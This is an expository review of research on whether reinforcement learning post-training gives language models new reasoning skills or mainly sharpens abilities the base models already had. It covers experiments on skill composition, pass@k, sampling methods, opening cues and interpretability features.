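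But that conclusion rests on a net gain of four questions, with five gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of the six changes would be gains 11% of the time. On the mathematics problems, three were gained and three lost, so individual results can change even when the total stays the same. A checkpoint saved 150 steps earlier solved 78 of the dependent-search questions, only one more than the base model. Sixty-four attempts are also too few to show that a question was out of reach, since a model with a 1% chance of solving it on each attempt would fail all 64 about half the time.

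Zhai and colleagues think RL made the model more likely to use search strategies that the base model already used and that more often led to a correct answer, which is closer to sharpening existing abilities than to adding new ones. Their experiment gives better evidence that RL and imitation have different effects. Another copy of the model, trained on worked examples of the same 200 questions, solved only 73 of the dependent-search questions. The RL model solved nine that this copy missed and missed only one that the copy solved. Testing larger models, more questions and a range of temperatures would show whether the pattern holds more widely.

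### Does one success in a thousand count as an ability?

Even with perfect measurements, researchers could disagree about what a rare success means. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, but argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are within practical limits. Dragoi and colleagues object that allowing so many attempts makes it hard to tell ability from chance.

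If a program can check every answer, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is useful, though finding a correct answer takes a lot of compute. Without such a check, the user can't pick out the right answer from 999 wrong ones. In that case, RL can make the model useful for a task where it was practically useless before, even if it only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do.

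The same success rate can also have different causes. Suppose a problem requires an unusual method, which a model tries once in 1,000 attempts and then carries out perfectly. Suppose a second problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right half the time, so it also succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. To solve the first problem reliably, the model only needs to choose the unusual method more often, but to solve the second it has to improve at all ten steps. Pass@k is nearly identical for the two problems. A hint that names the right method would help to tell them apart, because the model could then solve the first problem but would be as unreliable as before on the ten steps of the second.

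Pass@k can also make sharpening look like a new ability, because it counts only fully correct solutions. On a 20-step task, a base model that gets each step right half the time will almost certainly fail all 1,024 attempts. If RL then makes each step reliable, the ability would look new on a crossover plot, although the base model could already do each step. To rule this out, researchers need tasks that require a skill the base model lacks.

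## Has reinforcement learning been shown to teach a skill the base model lacked?

Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this question, because pre-training data is so large that nobody can be sure which tasks it already covers. Researchers have therefore invented tasks with new rules that can't have appeared in that data. They can also test each part of the skill before RL begins, and keep harder versions of the task out of training.

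These experiments give good evidence that RL can teach a model to combine operations it already knows, but much weaker evidence that RL can teach an operation the model lacks completely. Most of the experiments began with models that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so they usually compare the RL-trained model with that starting model rather than with a true base model.

### From no successes to almost complete success

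Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built a collection of programming tasks called DELTA. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about designing a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. One kind of machine removes a colour from the front of the tape and sends the robot down a path that depends on the colour, and another kind adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing these factories, explained it in the prompt, and wrote new puzzles. In one family, HAS, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

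Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO didn't help, because no answer earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. They then went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

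Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 programs per puzzle, or 768 in total. At a success rate of one in 10,000, a fully correct program would turn up about once every 13 steps. The partial credit seems to have made the search for correct programs feasible, though very slow. We would expect a long plateau followed by a jump when successes start out that rare.

Nobody showed the model a worked solution, so imitation can't explain the gain. It's harder to tell which grade of novelty the gain belongs to. Finding a sequence in a stream of symbols is a standard computer science exercise, and the model had probably seen it in other languages, but before RL it couldn't express the idea with these machines. The HAS puzzles are also so similar that one good design could solve nearly all of them. Asking the starting model to write small parts of a factory would show whether RL combined operations it could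 already do or supplied one it lacked.

Partial credit didn't work on a harder family, PREPEND. The partial-credit score rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were similar enough to the target puzzles. After training on some basic puzzles, the model almost completely mastered HAS if it practised recognising colour patterns, but not if it practised reading the colours as a binary number and comparing it with another number. The two kinds of practice puzzle were about equally difficult.

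Sun and colleagues studied transfer with a different task, in which the model writes a program to predict where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six basic kinds of problem, such as ones with a rotating container or added gravity, then tested it on other kinds.

| Test problems | Programs fully correct after RL |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
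| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| New combinations, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Unusual motion, such as a ball that repeats its path exactly | Near 0% |

The model had solved almost none of the new combinations before RL. The result in the last row is puzzling because a correct simulator should handle a repeating path without any new idea. Perhaps the programs worked only for the kinds of motion in the training problems, or small numerical errors kept the path from repeating exactly.

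### Combining two known functions

Suppose f removes the vowels from a word, and g reduces each run of a repeated letter to one letter. Applying f to "banana" gives "bnn", and applying g to that gives "bn". In the opposite order, g leaves "banana" unchanged and f then gives "bnn". A model that knows both functions still has to apply them in the right order and use the first result as the input to the second.

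Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used 25 functions like these, with meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time through rejection fine-tuning, in which a model answers many problems and then learns to imitate only its correct answers. The model could see each function's definition while answering, but the researchers removed the definitions before fine-tuning, so it had to memorise what each function did.

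They then trained copies of this model in different ways, without definitions, and tested them on functions left out of this second stage.

| Second stage of training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs also helped with four nested functions, where accuracy rose from about 1% to 15%. The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic arithmetic of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After RL on the string functions, including pairs, it solved 35%, without any RL on Countdown. A model that hadn't learned the basic arithmetic failed completely.

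Yuan and colleagues also used another language model to sort the errors on three-function problems. Before RL on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored all but one function. Afterwards this mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

Ignoring a nested function is an odd mistake for a model like Llama. The first stage of training may have caused it, since every problem in that stage contained only one function. If so, RL partly restored an ability that the first stage had suppressed. Testing the original Llama model on nested problems, with the definitions shown, would show how well it could combine functions before any of this training.

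Yuan and colleagues also point out that on harder problems, the RL-trained model's lead over the starting model widened as both got more attempts. On problems with five nested functions, the lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly 1,000. They consider this clear evidence of a new skill, but sharpening can produce the same pattern. If RL raised the success rate on every problem from 0.01% to 0.1%, the lead would grow from less than a tenth of a point with one attempt to about 54 points with 1,000. The results on held-out functions and deeper nesting are better evidence of a new skill.

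### Longer problems and new structures

A model that goes from handling two nested functions to handling four may have learned to combine functions in general, or only to repeat a familiar pattern more times. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown to distinguish these possibilities. They represented each solution as a tree showing which results feed into which operations.

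For example, (7 − 2) × (5 + 3) and 7 − (2 × (5 − 3)) both contain four numbers and three operations. The first multiplies two results that can be worked out separately. The second has to be worked out in order, starting with 5 − 3, because each later step uses the result of the one before. If a model has practised only on expressions with the first structure and can then solve puzzles that need the second, it has gone beyond its training even though the problems are the same length.

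Park and colleagues found that RL enabled models to solve problems with tree shapes absent from training and problems with more numbers than those in training. Models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. Trees that branch mainly to the right, like 7 − (2 × (5 − 3)), stayed difficult even compared with others of the same depth. A single average score or pass@k would hide this weakness.

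### Practising the parts is often not enough

*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier project by several of the researchers behind DELTA, is the best-known negative result. Models trained with RL on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed problems that required both at once. On problems that needed a different kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

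Yuan and colleagues think the models failed to combine skills because they never practised problems that required it. Their own model also failed when RL covered only single functions. But DELTA's bouncing-ball model trained only on single-skill problems and combined the skills well. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine, because code for gravity and code for a moving container can go in the same program, while a mathematical problem may need a new plan.

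*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Its tasks involve standard ways of storing data, such as lists and trees. In a single-operation problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composite problem, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

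One experiment compared RL on single operations with RL on composite problems, starting from the same model and training for the same number of steps. Training on single operations improved those operations but did little for composite problems, especially ones that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on composite problems improved both. The gap was widest on a task where the model had to work out several branches and merge them. Every version could do the single operations almost perfectly, but as the composite problems got longer, the accuracy of the version trained on single operations soon dropped to near zero. The version trained on composite problems did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply with length.

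Equal numbers of training steps may favour composite training, because each answer to a ten-operation problem gives practice in ten operations. That could explain why composite training matched single-operation training on single operations, but not the failure on merging, since the model already did single operations almost perfectly.

In a small test on requests to use software tools, He and colleagues found a similar pattern. Training on requests that needed one tool call didn't carry over well to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several helped with both. When a new task required an unfamiliar operation, such as handling several dimensions, training on composite tasks brought only modest gains.

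### What the model needs before RL

Even RL on composite problems can fail to teach a model to combine skills. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied a small Qwen model on arithmetic with 11 numbers and scrambled symbols. They first fine-tuned it on worked solutions, then used RL on composite problems with three to five parts, where the answer to each part feeds into the next. RL improved the model substantially if the worked solutions included some two-part problems, but not at all if they covered only the separate skills.

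Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The difficulty of the starting problems might explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues began RL with two-part problems, which their model sometimes solved, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with problems of at least three parts. If their model almost never solved those, GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. Running RL on two-part problems, with no two-part examples beforehand, would test this. Qu's toy experiment is consistent with this explanation, since RL taught a new combination only to the model that had already found it by chance a few times.

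The same study shows that RL can raise scores a lot without teaching a new method. The problems could be solved by working forward from the start or backward from the result, and each method suited half of them. A model that had learned both but chose between them at random scored 47% on harder problems, and RL raised this to 96%, mainly by teaching it which method to use when. A model that had learned only the forward method didn't discover the backward one through RL, and its score went from 57% to 58%.

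Cheng, Yin and colleagues argue in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) that RL can combine skills only after a model has learned each one separately. They wrote biographies of fictional people. Some questions required facts the model had memorised, others required facts given in the prompt, and composite questions required both. For a composite question, the prompt might name a magazine's new editor and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, which the model had to remember.

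The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on composite questions. A "relation" is a link such as "business partner of", and an unfamiliar relation appears in none of the training questions.

| Training | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, separate skills only | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Supervised, composite questions only | 90% | 76% | 18% |
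| Supervised on separate skills, then RL on composite questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Supervised on both kinds of question together | 80% | 63% | 43% |

Supervised training on composite questions can teach a model to recombine what it knows, at least in the task Cheng and colleagues used. Their model got 76% when the relations were familiar and only their combination was new. They conclude that this training leads to memorisation, and emphasise the fall from 90% to 18%, but the 18% is only for unfamiliar relations.

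RL's advantage is clearest with unfamiliar relations, but even there, supervised training on a mixture of separate and composite questions came within 8 points of RL. Cheng and colleagues object that large collections of composite examples are hard to obtain. That is a fair reason to prefer RL, but it doesn't show that only RL can teach the skill.

Learning the skills separately mattered, because RL on composite questions helped far less when the model had learned only one of them. But the claim that separate learning is strictly required goes too far. Over three training runs, a model that started with composite questions and then had RL averaged 67% on new chains of familiar relations, about the same as the 66% for separate skills followed by RL. On unfamiliar relations, the model that started with separate skills scored 49%, against 32% for the one that started with composite questions.

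### Can better single steps explain the gains?

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* offers a simpler explanation, that RL makes individual steps more reliable and these improvements multiply. In its example, if the success rate on each of five independent steps rises from 30% to 70%, the success rate on the whole problem rises from about 0.24% to 17%.

To test this, the researchers invented four algebraic systems and used RL to train models on single operations only. They then tested models from three families on problems with two to five operations. The product of the success rates on the single operations predicted performance on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The study also found that RL could make a model worse at some single operations while raising its average success rate.

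The study counts this as a new ability because it treats a problem as unsolvable if the base model fails 128 times. But with a success rate of 0.24%, the model would have a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. By the standard Yue and colleagues used on their smaller tests, the example is mostly sharpening.

The explanation also fails in some cases. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If success on longer problems depended only on that accuracy, the model should have solved about 81% of problems with two functions and 73% with three. It solved fewer than 25% of the two-function problems and almost none of the three-function problems. The model could apply each function but hadn't learned to chain them, so higher accuracy on single functions couldn't help much.

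He and colleagues give another reason why steps can fail inside a longer problem. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

chance of failing the whole problem ≤ C × error rate on single steps

C is at least the number of steps, and it grows if long problems produce intermediate results that are rare in single-step practice. In Yuan and colleagues' task, for example, the model practised single functions on strings of 3 to 10 letters, but a function that doubles every letter can produce a string of 20 as input for the next function. With ten steps and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 10% if practice covers the intermediate results perfectly. If some of them are five times rarer in practice than in the long problems, the limit rises to 50%.

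### Valid and invalid shortcuts

In all these experiments, the model had some pre-training that the researchers didn't control. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this by training a small model from scratch on an invented game. Each rule of the game replaces a short string with one letter, or one letter with a short string. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". Pre-training included only single steps like these.

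In the RL task, the model had to reduce a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. Solutions to hard problems didn't fit within that limit if the model took one step at a time. After about 5,000 iterations, it began merging steps more and more often, for example going straight from "bae" to "a", and by about 12,500 iterations merged steps were more common than single ones. At the two hardest levels, the starting model had failed all 32 problems, with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

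This result is probably the cleanest evidence of a new combination, because the researchers could check every step against the rules and knew the training data contained no merged steps. It isn't evidence of a completely new operation, because the model already knew both halves of each merged step. The starting model might also have solved more of the problems with a higher token limit.

The checks also show that invalid steps can raise a score, because the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. A version trained by rejection fine-tuning improved quickly, then stalled, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. The RL version made fewer invalid steps.

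Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how each method treats wrong answers. Suppose four of eight answers succeed, and an invalid step appears in one of the successful answers and three of the failed ones. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the successful answer, including the invalid step. GRPO rewards the step once and penalises it three times, so the step becomes less likely. If a shortcut were more common in successful answers than in failed ones, GRPO would reinforce it even if it were invalid.

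Pre-training still determined what RL could find. RL reliably produced merged steps only if the pre-training data often contained several reductions in a row. When reductions were just as frequent but more scattered, RL rarely produced merged steps.

The team repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, using a task that involved simplifying logical circuits written in unfamiliar symbols. On four levels of problems too long for single steps, the starting model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a simplification that neither the examples nor the RL problems had required. However, Qwen's pre-training data probably included ordinary logic, so part of the improvement may come from applying existing knowledge to new symbols.

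### Which explanations the controls rule out

| Study | Most attempts given to the starting model | Comparison with imitation | What the tests held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 128 | None in the main experiment | New puzzles, harder and combined simulations |
| Yuan and colleagues | About 1,000 | Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems | Other functions, deeper nesting |
| Cheng and colleagues | 512 | Supervised training on the same composite questions | New chains, unfamiliar relations |
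| He and colleagues | Not a test of many attempts | Supervised training on generated solutions | Problems up to three times as long |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | 1,024 | Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems | Harder levels than in training |

Researchers need to test each skill separately to tell whether a model has learned a new operation or a new combination of skills it already had. The studies by Yuan, Cheng, He and their respective colleagues all included such tests, and Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule the model had practised. DELTA's main experiment is harder to classify because it lacked these tests.

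Rejection fine-tuning is a useful comparison because the model learns from its own correct answers, as in RL, but never from its wrong ones. It did worse than RL in both studies that used it. Supervised training on ready-made solutions also did worse than RL in He and colleagues' experiment. It worked well on problems of the lengths used in training but failed on longer ones.

These studies don't compare RL with supervised training that uses the same total amount of computation. They match the problems, and sometimes the number of steps, but RL uses extra computation to generate many answers to every problem. A weak supervised method can also exaggerate RL's advantage. Limozin and colleagues found software bugs that had exaggerated the advantage of other methods in this way. Cheng and colleagues' mixture shows how much choosing better supervised examples can narrow the gap.

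### From small tasks to the largest models

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and tasks with a few precisely defined operations. They show that RL can produce new combinations under favourable conditions, but they don't show how often this happens when a developer trains a leading model on a broad mixture of problems.

*Composition-RL* (2026) comes closer to ordinary training. It joined existing problems with checkable answers into pairs, so that the model needed the answer to the first problem to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Practice on combined problems therefore helps beyond toy tasks and very small models. But the models trained on the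 original problems could already solve many of these chains, so the gains are mostly evidence of greater reliability.

Pre-training teaches large models a huge number of separate skills, so if RL is good at combining skills, it has far more to combine in these models. But that also makes it almost impossible to show that a model lacked a particular combination before RL.

The conditions that made DELTA work are also harder to arrange in a broad training run. Programming tests make partial credit easy to give, while many other tasks have only a right or wrong final answer. Sun and colleagues warn that a large mixture dilutes the hardest problems. If HAS puzzles had made up 1% of the training problems, a fully correct program would have appeared about once in 1,300 steps at the start, instead of once in 13. The run could easily have ended before the jump, and its flat curve would have been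 poor evidence that RL couldn't teach the skill.

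## What did training change in the model's choices and internal workings?

Researchers can also study what RL added by finding a difference between the two models' answers and making the same change to the base model by hand. If the altered base model then scores as well as the trained one, that change is enough to produce the gain. The usual measure is the share of the gain recovered:

share recovered = (altered base model's score − base model's score) / (trained model's score − base model's score)

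If RL raises a score from 40% to 60% and the altered base model reaches 55%, the change recovers 75% of the gain.

### Borrowing a few words from the trained model

The October 2026 study *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tried several such changes on Qwen3-4B-Base. It used 120 AIME problems, on which GRPO had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model's answers typically began with "Alright", contained "Wait" about 5.7 times on average, compared with 0.3 for the base model, and were twice as long as the base model's.

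In the main experiment, both models predicted each next token from the answer so far. The base model sampled the token as usual unless the two disagreed on the most likely one, in which case the trained model's choice was used. They disagreed at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's choices there recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%).

| Change to the base model | pass@1 | Share of the gain recovered |
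|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Trained model's token wherever the two disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own most likely token wherever the two disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | Below zero |
| RL itself | 19.3% | 100% |

Replacing a token also stops the base model from sampling one at random, which might help by itself. To check this, the researchers used the base model's own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed. This added 1.5 points to the effect of the opening, while the trained model's tokens added 5.2, so most of the benefit after the opening came from the particular tokens the trained model chose.

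The 35% for the opening is a rough figure. Starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. Part of the effect may also come from repairing a poor prompt. In 43% of cases, "Alright" replaced the token "Assistant", a label from chat transcripts, so the base model was about to continue the transcript layout instead of starting on the problem.

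Inserting "Wait" into the base model's output by fixed rules made its answers worse. One rule inserted it whenever the model started a new section right after a formula. Another inserted it whenever "Wait" was among the five most likely next tokens. Under that second rule, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model wrote "Wait" almost six times per answer. Reflection words helped only where the trained model put them, if they helped at all. A rule that learned where to insert "Wait" might do better than these crude ones. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3% were openings or words like "Wait".

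### Small changes with large effects

Four percent comes to about 250 borrowed tokens per answer, and the base model continues from every one of them. Its answers grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, close to the trained model's 6,500. A chess grandmaster who overruled a novice on two moves in fifty could win the novice many games, but that wouldn't mean the novice already played at nearly that level. Similarly, the trained model processed the whole answer and determined both which tokens to replace and what to replace them with. So although the experiment shows where the two models' choices differ, it doesn't show that the base model already had 90% of the ability.

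A useful control would repeat the procedure with a distilled model, which may well have learned skills from its teacher that the base model lacked. If a few of the distilled model's tokens were also enough to recover most of its gain, the same result for a model trained with reinforcement learning would not be evidence of sharpening.

The shares in the table can't be added together as if they were separate causes. The borrowed tokens include "Alright", so the 35% is already part of the 90.5%. Even changes that share no tokens can overlap. Suppose a model fails only because it doesn't finish its answers, and either of two changes would fix that. Each change alone would recover 100% of the gain, so the shares would total 200%. If the model needed both changes, neither would recover anything alone. The later tokens add 5.2 points after "Alright", but they might add less after a different opening.

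Borrowing tokens also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined procedure solved 67.5% of problems, against 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be chance. Using the trained model for 92% of whole attempts and the base model for the rest solved only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining the two within an answer. A model can therefore gain from RL's choices while losing less of the variety that lets base models catch up at high k. However, the procedure has to run both models at every token.

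### Where opening cues get their effect

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found openings that recovered much more of the gain. For each base model, they listed 20 likely openings and picked the one that made the model's sampled answers agree most often, without looking at the correct answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", which raised MATH-500 pass@1 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright," raised it from 72% to 87%, about as high as RL did.

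RL made the same openings more common. The probability of opening with "Okay" rose from 14% to 65% in Olmo, and the probability of opening with "Alright," rose from 4% to 58% in Qwen3-14B. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models differed most in the first two tokens and little after that. Longer answers can't explain the effect, because some other openings produced answers that were twice as long but scored lower than answers with no fixed opening.

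To find out why "Okay" works, Wang and colleagues looked at the last part of Olmo's pre-training data, where "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (worked solutions written by other models). They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout this data and repeated that stage of training. When the retrained model's answers opened with "Chicken", it scored 37.2% on MATH-500, up from 2.4% with unedited data. In another version, they also put "Okay," before short questions in the data. Opening with "Okay" then led the model to write a new question instead of solving the given one, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. The word's effect evidently depends on what followed it in the training data and little on its meaning.

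The base model in these experiments had therefore seen many long, self-checking solutions before any RL. RL only had to make such solutions common, which is sharpening. The result is weaker evidence about base models without such data, and Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

The cue also has to come early. Olmo scored about 70% with "Okay" inserted at the start of the first or second paragraph. With the word at the start of the third to sixth paragraph, it scored 23–30%, less than the 38% it got without the word. A cue seems to set how the model answers from the outset, which may be one reason forcing "Wait" into the middle of an answer did harm.

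### Sharpening without training

If RL only sharpens the base model's output distribution, sampling the base model differently should give the same result. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales. They used α = 4, so an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

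Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it works one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with token A or B. A leads to one complete answer with a probability of 40%, and B leads to three with 20% each. With α = 2, lowering the temperature squares the probability of each first token, which gives weights of 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so it favours B. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete answer before adding them up, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for B, so it favours A, which leads to the most probable complete answer.

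Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result with a method called power sampling. Their program repeatedly rewrites the answer from a random point onward and accepts or rejects the new version according to its probability. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with a low temperature, 74.8% with power sampling, and 78.5% after GRPO training.

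Power sampling recovered 87% of the gain without any training. But the low temperature alone recovered 67%, so sharpening whole answers contributed only about a fifth of the gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* started from a fairly low temperature of 0.6 and found that power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500 for three models. The two studies agree quite well on this test once we account for the starting temperature.

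On AIME, power sampling did not improve the base model's score. It averaged 10.9% over the 120 problems, compared with 11.7% for always choosing the model's most likely next token.

Problem difficulty probably explains much of this. If a right answer is 1.5 times as probable as a wrong one, power sampling with α = 4 makes it about five times as probable. If the wrong answer is more probable, power sampling amplifies it in the same way. Qwen3-4B-Base gets 71% of MATH-500 answers right but only 10% on AIME, so its most probable answers on AIME are usually wrong. RL doesn't have this problem because its reward depends on whether the answer is right.

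The sampler may also have failed on the longer AIME answers. Karan and Du built answers in blocks of 192 tokens and made ten rewriting attempts per block. The AIME test kept the ten attempts and 16 blocks but allowed 8,192 tokens, so each block could be up to 512 tokens long. The share of answers ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the original sampler wastes most of its attempts at points where the next token is already almost certain, and makes too few at the points that decide the answer. A better sampler might therefore do better on AIME. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a much faster sampler that usually matches or beats the original, but it was tested on MATH-500, GSM8K, the science test GPQA and the programming test HumanEval, not on AIME.

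Problem difficulty doesn't fully explain how much of RL's gain an opening cue recovers. Qwen3-14B's cue matched RL even on AIME 2024, while "Alright" recovered only 35% of the smaller model's gain on four years of AIME problems. Wang and colleagues allowed almost four times as many tokens per answer and trained Qwen3-14B with RL for 300 steps on MATH problems, whereas the smaller model was trained for 460 steps on DAPO-Math-17k. A stronger RL run produces a larger gain for the cue to match, so the share recovered depends on the quality of the training as well as on the base model.

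### Format first, some reasoning later

Researchers have also looked for changes inside the model. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers label each feature by the text that activates it most, such as line breaks or arithmetic signs.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary of features on activity from the starting model and all its RL checkpoints, because features with the same number in separately trained dictionaries are unrelated. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions. RL substantially changed only about ten features. Those that grew were mostly active on line breaks, mathematical formatting, arithmetic signs and the starts of new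 steps.

Du and colleagues also scored the answers strictly and leniently. After 600 steps, the strict score had risen from 5.0% to 17.5%, a factor of 3.5. The lenient score had risen only from 27.5% to 30.8%, a factor of 1.12, which could easily be chance. The remaining factor of about 3.1 came from putting right answers in the required format. When they strengthened the features that had grown during RL in the starting model, its strict score reached 19.2%, slightly higher than after RL. Strengthening these features is therefore enough to reproduce the gain, which was mainly in format.

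About 86% of the growth in features happened in the first 50 steps. The score then levelled off because the training schedule kept shrinking the updates. With the update size held constant for another 2,000 steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. By then 98% of answers were in the required format, so the strict score was also 40.8%. A developer who stopped at the plateau would have concluded that RL taught the model only formatting, when it could also make more of its answers correct.

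To test whether such gains were new, Du and colleagues took 29 school problems from GSM8K that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. This is clear evidence of sharpening, but on easy problems. The base model had failed them only when it always chose its most likely token, and 23.5% of its sampled attempts were correct.

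Worked examples in the prompt gave a similar result. They raised the base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%. RL raised it to 76.0%, so the examples recovered 97% of the gain from RL. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, which is 36% of the gain from RL, which raised it to 61.4%.

Another group of features seems to matter for arithmetic itself. Switching them off in the trained model lowered its lenient GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off a set of formatting features made almost no difference. The base model has these arithmetic features too, but they fade as it writes an answer, while in the trained model they stay active. Forcing them to stay active in the base model added only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL, because the trained model coordinates the features in a way that constant activation doesn't reproduce.

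The method could miss a new skill, partly because the dictionary left more than half of the variation in the model's activity unexplained. Du and colleagues also measured the main changes in a layer close to the output and at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Changes in layout are likely to stand out there, but a new way of solving problems might appear only partway through an answer.

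### Thirteen features that seem to appear from nothing

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about new features. It followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through 29 checkpoints and found 13 features whose scores started near zero and rose during training. One was active on "The final answer is" followed by a box, another on phrases such as "Identify the condition", and a third on "we can write". The researchers say RL "appears to construct from scratch" the behaviours these features encode, and that the low early scores rule out the possibility that RL merely strengthened existing features.

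That conclusion doesn't follow, because a score near zero is compatible with an active feature. The study used a measure called ReasonScore, which in simplified form is

score = feature's share of all activity on reasoning words − its share of all activity on other words

A feature that supplies 0.01% of the activity on both reasoning words and other words scores zero, however strongly it fires. Its score can rise without RL building anything, either because it becomes less active on other words or because other features become less active on reasoning words.

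The choice of dictionary also biases the search toward finding features that grew. The researchers trained the dictionary only on the final checkpoint, so it is best at describing activity that is common at the end of training. They then searched its 24,576 features for ones that started near zero and ended higher. If one feature in a thousand met that description by chance, they would find about 25. Running the same search on a model trained with random rewards would show how many to expect.

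The first checkpoint in the series comes from step 2, so the base model isn't included, though it probably differs little from that checkpoint. A simple test would show more conclusively than either measurement whether the base model already had the feature. The researchers could give it a finished solution containing "The final answer is", a phrase it could almost certainly write itself, and check whether the feature becomes active as the model reads it. If it does, the base model already had the feature but rarely wrote the text that activates it.

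### Steering the base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a base model can produce the trained model's kinds of reasoning steps when pushed to. They used small sparse autoencoders to sort the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that made it write that kind of step. The base model then wrote the answers. Where the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activity determined which kind of step to push the base model towards.

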